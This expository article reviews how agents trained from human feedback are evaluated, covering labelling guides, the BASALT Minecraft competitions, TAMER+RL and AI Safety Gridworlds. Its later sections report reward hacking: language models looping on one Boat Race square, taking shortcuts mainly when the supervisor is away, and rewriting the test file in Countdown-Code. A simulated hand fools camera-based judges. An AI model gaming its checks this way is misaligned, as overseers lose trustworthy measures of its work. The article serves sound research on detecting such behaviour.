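| Qbert | Changing the colour of blocks is good; jumping off the side or running into enemies is very bad |
| Seaquest | Shoot fish and enemy submarines, pick up divers, and do not run out of air |

The Reacher instruction even specifies how to add up distances. If the penalty is the squared distance, a clip with one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 loses 0 + 4 = 4, while a clip with two steps at distance 1 loses 1 + 1 = 2. If the penalty is the distance itself, both clips lose 2 and the correct answer is a tie. A labeller without the guide would have no reason to choose one rule over the other.

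The Atari guide also told contractors that a clip showing the agent's death was definitely bad. The researchers gave the simulated labeller a similar preference by adding a penalty when a game ended, except in Pong.

### What the score can test after these changes

With these changes, the labellers were passing on a goal that the researchers had already written down, once as a reward function and again as instructions. A high held-out return shows that an agent can learn this stated goal from comparisons. It gives little evidence about whether the method captures what people want when nobody has told them what to prefer. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. People judging it would have no instructions derived from a reward function, and might disagree about how runny the egg should be.

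A defender of these experiments can reply that the stated aim of Christiano and colleagues was only to do nearly as well as reinforcement learning on the real reward, with much scarcer feedback. A known target helps test this, because if the contractors had been free to pursue their own goals, a low score would not have shown whether the method worked.

This defence works for the benchmark results, but not for broader claims about human judgment. OpenAI wrote that feedback sometimes does better than the normal reward because the human shapes the reward better than the person who wrote the normal one. Its evidence was a higher score on the normal reward, which can show that people helped the agent learn which behaviour scores well, but not that they had a better goal in mind.

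### Backflips on video

For tasks without a reward, Christiano and colleagues published videos. One shows the backflipping robot, which learned to land upright and flip again. Another shows a two-legged running robot that learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. The researchers gave all the feedback for these behaviours themselves and report no success rates.

Readers can judge a backflip by watching the videos, and it is hard to find a better test for something so recognisable. A formula could easily be a worse measure. OpenAI's hand-written backflip reward multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that includes the robot's height. If researchers held out this formula as the measure of success, the agent trained on it would probably score higher than the one trained on human feedback, although OpenAI found its flip less elegant.

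A single video could still show a lucky run, or something the robot tends to do anyway. *PEBBLE* offers stronger evidence by training the same robot to do different things, such as waving different legs or spinning in opposite directions. A natural tendency could not explain spinning in both directions. *PEBBLE* also teaches a backflip with only 50 comparisons.

### Minecraft agents and human judges

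To rank many agents without a reward, researchers need independent judges and a way to turn their opinions into scores. The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 used both. Teams built agents for four tasks in the video game Minecraft:

- find a cave without digging down from the surface;
- build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it;
- build a pen next to a village house and put at least two animals of the same kind in it;
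- build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

Shah, Wild and colleagues, who proposed the competition, chose Minecraft partly because other game worlds can give away the goal. In each match, a judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world, and decided which had done better. The organisers turned these decisions into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that gives each agent an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. Leaving draws aside, the probability that agent A beats agent B is

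Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β is the amount by which an agent's performance varies from match to match. If both uncertainties are negligible and the skills differ by β, A wins 76% of the time. An unexpected result changes the estimates more than an expected one. As with predicted rewards, only differences matter, so a TrueSkill score has no natural zero.

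For each task, the organisers subtracted the average score and divided by the standard deviation s of the scores, or by 1 if s was less than 1. Without this minimum, a trivial difference between nearly identical agents could decide the competition. If s were 0.1, for example, a gap of 0.1 would become a gap of 1.

### The 2021 results

About 300 people registered for the 2021 MineRL BASALT competition, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists the scores, which took thousands of comparisons to determine. The baseline agent imitated demonstrations.

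| Team | Average | Waterfall | Cave | House | Animal pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 2.81 | −0.23 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 0.21 | 1.07 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| mina | 0.05 | −0.71 | 0.80 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, behind obsidian at 0.74, NotYourRL at 0.69 and mina at 0.30. Only 0.12 separated first place from third, and the organisers thought a second evaluation might well reorder the top three. TrueSkill's standard deviation for one agent on one task was typically about 0.7, so an average over four tasks could have a standard deviation of up to 0.35 if the errors were independent.

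The public leaderboard during the competition had too few comparisons to be reliable, and its ranking was completely different from the final one, so teams had little help in judging whether a change had improved their agent. The team NotYourRL trained a reward model that predicted the preferred clip with over 80% accuracy on every task, but it saw no improvement in the agent's behaviour and submitted an agent trained by imitation instead. The preferences in that experiment came from simple rules, such as always preferring a human demonstration to an agent's clip, so it did not test real human feedback.

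### The 2022 results

The second competition had 63 teams, up from 37. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter evaluation. The judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They had to have a strong record on the site, pass a Minecraft quiz and justify every choice in writing. The organisers discarded 417 poor answers, about 12% of the total, and kept 3,049 from 65 people.

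Judges called a draw in 28% to 44% of matches, depending on the task, compared with 80% in 2021. Milani and colleagues caution that the drop may be due to the new judges, who replaced a small group of contractors.

The organisers also included two expert human players and an agent that acted at random.

| Player | Average | Waterfall | Cave | House | Animal pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.42 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 2.46 |
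| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.21 | 0.31 | 1.11 | 0.28 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.19 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.41 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.29 | −1.80 | −1.16 | −1.14 |

Comparison with the human players shows that even the winner was far from doing the tasks well. GoUp's average of 0.73 can't be compared directly with the 2021 winner's 0.67, because each score is relative to the other players in that year's matches.

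The ranking also provides little evidence about learning from human feedback, because the rules allowed any method and the judges rated finished agents. GoUp combined hand-written scripts with networks trained to recognise things such as caves and animals. KAIROS, which this time learned from comparisons between videos of its agent as well as from demonstrations, finished slightly below the imitation baseline. To measure what the comparisons contributed, a team would have to train the same agent without them and enter both.

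### Reusing the judgments

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) published the 2022 judgments as a benchmark, along with 361 hours of recordings of people doing the four tasks. To evaluate a new agent, researchers still need human judges to compare it with recordings of the 17 earlier players on a fixed set of test worlds, but they don't have to repeat the old comparisons. Later agents therefore share a reference group, which the two competitions lacked.

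The judges had also answered more specific questions, such as which player chose a better place for the waterfall. GoUp created waterfalls about as often as the human players, but chose worse locations and took worse pictures. A test that only checked for a waterfall would have missed this. Milani and colleagues suggest using the random agent to check the judges. The random agent should do badly on every question except the one about harming the village, since an agent that achieves nothing also does little damage.

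They also propose supplementing people with automated judges to get quick feedback during development. One risk is that these judges share a bias. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, had four commercial vision-language models rate the gait of a simulated humanoid. All four gave higher ratings to jerkier movement, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.82. The models also largely agreed with each other, so checking one against another would not have exposed the problem. Fu and colleagues suggest that large limb movements look confident on video and that people who watch sport have a similar taste, but their correlations come from models, not human judges.

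Other projects have used smaller human comparisons. *Eureka* (2023), in which a language model writes reward functions, tested whether human comments could produce a more natural run. It showed 20 students from outside the project two videos in random order, one of a humanoid trained with the comments and one of the best agent trained without them, whose success was measured by forward speed. *ICPL* (2024) used human votes to evaluate a humanoid's jump, because a minimal numerical measure would probably have favoured a robot that merely lifted its legs. Guided by a volunteer's choices, the robot learned to bend its legs and lower its body before jumping.

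### Comparing the two measures

Human judging costs far more than evaluating with a held-out reward, which researchers can plot throughout training almost for free. The judgments in *BEDD* took 273 hours and cost $14,849, or about $4.87 per comparison and $873 per player. Shah, Wild and colleagues had expected about $100 per submission. The Atari labels that Christiano and colleagues used for training cost less than a cent each, because the labellers watched clips of one or two seconds, while the *BEDD* judges watched whole Minecraft attempts.

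The held-out reward is also easier to repeat. Shah, Wild and colleagues accepted that different people would not give identical verdicts, but hoped that enough matches would produce similar rankings. The close finish in 2021 shows that thousands of matches may not be enough when agents are similar.

Neither the held-out reward nor a human's judgment of success is automatically independent of the training labels. A game score is independent of labellers who decide for themselves what good play is, less independent of labellers who follow a guide based on the score, and not at all independent of a simulated labeller whose labels are computed from it. Human judges are independent if they took no part in training, as in the *Eureka* test. When the same researchers train an agent and assess videos of it, they may overlook the same faults both times.

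Even new judges can make the same mistakes as the labellers if they watch the same kind of video. OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. This could easily fool a new judge watching from the same camera, but a reward computed from the object's position would have exposed the failure. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

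A held-out reward has this advantage only while it includes things that labellers cannot see. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalty, which made the score fairer to the labellers, who could not see torque, but also meant that the score no longer measured it. Measuring total torque separately would have revealed whether a robot ran well on video by straining its motors, without counting the strain against the feedback.

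## Adding the environment reward back into training

If a task already has a reward, a developer who only wants a capable agent has little reason to ignore it. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) argued that human feedback and environment reward make up for each other's weaknesses. In chess, the usual reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every earlier move, so the agent gets no sign of which moves mattered. A human trainer can approve of a good move at once, but trainers make mistakes, get bored and may accept mediocre play. TAMER agents, which choose the action with the highest predicted approval, learned faster at first than agents trained on the environment reward, but many of the reward-trained agents later overtook the TAMER agents.

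Knox and Stone called the reward "flawless" because, together with the rules of the environment, it defines optimal behaviour. Under that definition, human feedback can help an agent reach the goal sooner, but it can't change the goal.

### Eight ways to use a trainer's model

In their method, TAMER+RL, a person first trains a TAMER agent. Its model of the trainer's approval, Ĥ, then stays fixed while a second agent learns from the environment reward. The second agent used SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates Q(s, a), the expected return of each action. Knox and Stone tested eight ways for Ĥ to influence this agent in Mountain Car. In the table, w and p shrink by 2% after each episode and c stays constant. The names in brackets come from their later work.

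| How Ĥ enters | Effect compared with SARSA(λ) alone |
|---|---|
| Add it to the reward: R + wĤ (reward shaping) | Helped |
| Give it to the Q-function as an extra input | Hurt |
| Train Q to match cĤ before learning starts | Helped slightly |
| Replace Q with Q + cĤ when choosing actions and when updating Q (Q augmentation) | Helped |
| Add an extra action, "do what the TAMER agent would do" | Hurt with a typical trainer's model, helped with the best one |
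| Choose the action with the highest Q + wĤ, but update Q as usual (action biasing) | Helped most |
| Let the TAMER agent choose the action with probability p (control sharing) | Helped |
| Add c(φ(s) − φ(previous s)) to the reward, where φ(s) is the highest Ĥ in state s | Little effect |

In action biasing, the trainer's influence fades as w shrinks. Suppose Q is −100 for coasting and −101 for accelerating, while Ĥ is −0.5 for coasting and 0.8 for accelerating. With w = 10, the totals Q + wĤ are −105 and −93, so the car accelerates. If Q stayed the same, the car would still accelerate after 100 episodes, when w is 1.33, but it would coast after 200 episodes, when w is only 0.18.

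Agents using the more successful techniques ended up performing better than both SARSA(λ) alone and the typical TAMER agent. In most cases, SARSA(λ) did not catch up even with 1,000 episodes instead of 500. The last technique in the table probably did little because a trainer's signals show which action is better in a given state, but not which states are better.

The starting values of Q also mattered. SARSA(λ) on its own learned best when all values started at 0, which is too high in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. With human guidance, starting at 0 was harmful. The agent most often tried the actions the trainer favoured, and because values could only fall, those actions soon looked worse than ones it had never tried. Starting the values near −120 avoided this.

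In 2012, Knox and Stone retested the four named techniques in Mountain Car and in a pole-balancing task. Action biasing and control sharing did best in both. Reward shaping, the most common suggestion in earlier research, made no significant difference to pole-balancing. Techniques worked better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they interfered with the updates to Q. Action biasing leads the agent to try actions the trainer likes, but the agent still learns their value from the environment.

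### Feedback during reinforcement learning

TAMER+RL originally required the trainer to finish before reinforcement learning began. In the 2012 version, a trainer can step in at any time, so the weight on Ĥ has to depend on where the trainer has recently given feedback. The agent describes its situation by a list of features f, scaled between 0 and 1, and keeps a trace e for each feature. A trace rises towards 1 when its feature is active during training and decays when training stops. The weight on Ĥ is

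β = c (e · f) / (f₁ + f₂ + …),

where c sets the maximum. With two features and traces of 1 and 0, a situation with features (0.8, 0.2) gets a weight of 0.8c. A situation with features (0.1, 0.9), which is less like those in which the trainer gave feedback, gets only 0.1c.

Action biasing and control sharing both beat SARSA(λ) in both tasks, whether training started immediately or after 20 to 25 episodes. But each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and the trainer was one of the researchers.

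### DQN-TAMER

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, applied a similar idea to deep networks. One network learns Q from the environment reward, as in DQN, and another learns Ĥ from feedback, as in Deep TAMER. The agent chooses the action with the highest

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a).

The weights α_h and α_q both start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. Setting α_h to zero gives DQN, and setting α_q to zero gives Deep TAMER.

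The agents had to find the goal in a small maze or, in a second task, pick up a taxi passenger and drive to a destination. A program simulated the human by sending +1 when the agent moved closer to its target and −1 otherwise. The feedback often arrived one or two steps late, and sometimes the program sent nothing. It measured distance as if there were no walls, so it could send −1 for a necessary detour. Such mistakes do limited damage when α_h fades.

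Adding the feedback directly to the reward helped DQN in the maze only when the feedback wasn't delayed. With a delay, the advantage disappeared because the agent credited the feedback to the wrong action. In another test, when the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the reward and did best in both tasks. This could reduce labelling costs, since a person can stop giving feedback long before the agent has finished training.

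### Adding a learned reward to the task reward

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead used human feedback to change what the agent aims for. Their simulated off-road vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People answered 350 queries about which of two drives they preferred, and gave reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A reward model learned from the answers, and the vehicle then trained on

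r_total = r_env + λ r_human,

where r_env is the task reward and λ stays fixed during training.

The scale of the learned reward matters when it is added to the task reward, but not when it is used alone. Suppose one route earns 10 from the task and 2 from the reward model, and another earns 8 and 5. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 11 and 10.5, so the first route scores higher. If the reward model's outputs double, the totals become 12 and 13, and the second route scores higher. Comparisons alone do not determine how many points of task reward a human preference is worth. Nayak and colleagues normalised both rewards and, in some versions, penalised the reward model for large or rapidly changing outputs.

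With λ = 0.2, the combined reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. A second experiment varied how the reward model learned, and three annotators judged pairs of drives without knowing which agent had produced each drive.

| What the reward model learned from | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Annotators' preference, λ = 0.1 | Annotators' preference, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
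| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Preferences, with the output penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Preferences and reasons, with the output penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Preferences alone did not improve on the task reward's 67.5%. Giving preferences more weight also made annotators less likely to choose the resulting drives. The output penalty appears to have helped at least as much as the reasons did, although differences of a few points are within the variation between runs.

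### What the score can no longer show

Training on both human feedback and the environment reward gave these systems better exploration, higher final scores or less dependence on a trainer who stays to the end, but the reward was no longer an independent measure of success. If an agent trained on both signals scores well, the reward alone may have been enough. Comparing it with an agent trained only on the reward shows what the feedback added, but even a large difference does not show that feedback alone would have been enough. Testing that requires a third agent that never receives the reward.

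The score also becomes less useful for detecting reward hacking, because an agent can now raise it by exploiting a flaw in the environment reward.

The way the signals are combined also determines whether the agent follows the person or the score when they disagree. Under TAMER+RL and DQN-TAMER, the person's influence fades, so the agent ends up pursuing the score. These methods would not have worked for the labellers who taught an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars, because the agent would eventually have learned from the score to overtake. A fixed λ preserves the person's influence, but a researcher has to choose how much weight to give it.

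The fix is to measure success with something that neither the environment reward nor the human feedback includes. In the study by Nayak and colleagues, the success rate is not independent of the task reward, which already includes a large bonus for reaching the goal and a large penalty for collisions. The annotators' blind judgments are more independent, though the annotators may share the preferences of the people who trained the reward model.

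### A visible reward and a hidden one

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a second measure into a set of small worlds. The agent trains on a visible reward R, while the researchers score it on a performance function R\* that it never observes. In some of the worlds the two functions differ on purpose:

- **Boat Race.** The boat should sail clockwise around a track of eight squares, four of which have arrows. Entering an arrow square in the right direction earns 3, and every step costs 1. R\* measures progress around the track.
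- **Absent Supervisor.** A short cut to the goal crosses a square with a penalty of 30. In half of the episodes the supervisor is away, and the penalty disappears from R but remains in R\*.
- **Tomato Watering.** R counts the tomatoes that look watered, and R\* counts those that are. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, all of them look watered.
- **Side Effects.** A box blocks the direct route to the goal. R\* subtracts points if the agent pushes the box somewhere it cannot easily be moved back from.

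In Boat Race, a full lap takes 8 steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4, or 0.5 per step. Moving on and off one arrow square takes 2 steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1, which is also 0.5 per step, so the visible reward gives the agent no reason to sail around the track instead.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. In all four worlds, both learned to earn a high visible reward but scored poorly on the hidden function, R\*. The researchers deliberately made the two functions differ, because designers of real systems also leave things out of their rewards, though one could object that the test is unfair because the agent has no way of knowing what R\* contains.

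They suggest human feedback as one possible remedy, provided nobody gives feedback on the agent's behaviour in the world used for evaluation. They warn that an agent trained using R\* would not represent progress. A researcher could therefore train an agent on both R and human feedback and still have R\* as an independent test.

### Language models in the gridworlds

Two 2026 studies put language models into these worlds. The models could receive rewards but did not learn from human feedback, so the results show what a hidden measure can reveal but not how well human feedback works.

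Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models a text version of each world without explaining the goal or the rewards. The average scores over 100 episodes of up to 50 steps were:

| Model | Absent Supervisor, visible | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Tomato Watering, visible | Tomato Watering, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | 10.72 | 3.64 |
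| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 7.78 | 3.78 |

In Absent Supervisor, each unpunished crossing creates a gap of 30 between the two scores. GPT-5-mini's gap of 14.70 equals about one such crossing every two episodes, as expected if it took the short cut nearly every time the supervisor was away. But the models also preferred the short cut when the supervisor was present. They had not been told about the penalty, so their behavior looks more like ignorance than an attempt to avoid being caught.

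Training on the visible reward produced clearer evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In Boat Race, the two largest models reached a visible reward of about 22, close to the maximum of 25 in 50 steps, by moving back and forth on one arrow, while their hidden score stayed near 0. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of 25. An agent that always took the shortcut could average at most 50 − 15 = 35 on the visible reward, so this model had probably learned to take it mainly when the supervisor was away.

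Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to a failure to explore, and found that prompts encouraging exploration did not help. But better exploration could not have fully solved the problem, because the shortcut earns more visible reward when the supervisor is away. An agent that explored thoroughly would have even more reason to take it.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) left the models' weights unchanged and instead had the model review its results and rewrite its own instructions after every three episodes. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw only the visible reward, its median scores were 45 visible and 35 hidden in Side Effects, and 37 visible and 17 hidden in Absent Supervisor. In Boat Race it normally sailed the right way and scored 10 visible and 20 hidden, but after reviewing its rewards it fell to −5 and −10. Gallego describes this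 as reward hacking, but the visible reward fell too, so the model had also become worse at earning reward. The model also read in its summaries that there had been no safety warnings, even after dangerous actions, which may have misled it.

Other agents received a warning after each dangerous step. With these warnings, Claude's median hidden score rose to 43 in Side Effects and 25 in Absent Supervisor. Because Gallego computed the warnings largely from R\*, the hidden score was no longer fully independent of them. The warnings also have the same limits as labels from a simulated labeller.

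### Tests kept back from language models

Developers also train language models on mathematics and programming tasks where a program checks the answers and the result serves as the training reward. Researchers can hold out a stricter check for evaluation, as *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does with a number puzzle. For example, if the model has to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model receives one file for its solution and another that tests it, and can edit both. It earns the training reward if the test passes. A hidden check compares the answer with the original puzzle, so it catches a model that changes the target or rewrites the test to accept anything.

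Of eight models trained directly on the visible test, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then took models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated, but they passed quality control because the filter used the visible test. Two of the models went on to cheat in most of their answers, and in over 96% of them in the final evaluation. Their visible reward rose while their real performance collapsed. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated.

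A flawed test does not always do so much harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared code models trained on weak tests with models trained on stricter ones, with five runs of each. On new tasks scored with strict tests, the models trained on strict tests were ahead by only 0.20 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The harm may be smaller here because a gap in a set of tests rewards a particular wrong program on a particular task, whereas a model that learns to rewrite the test can pass every task the same way.
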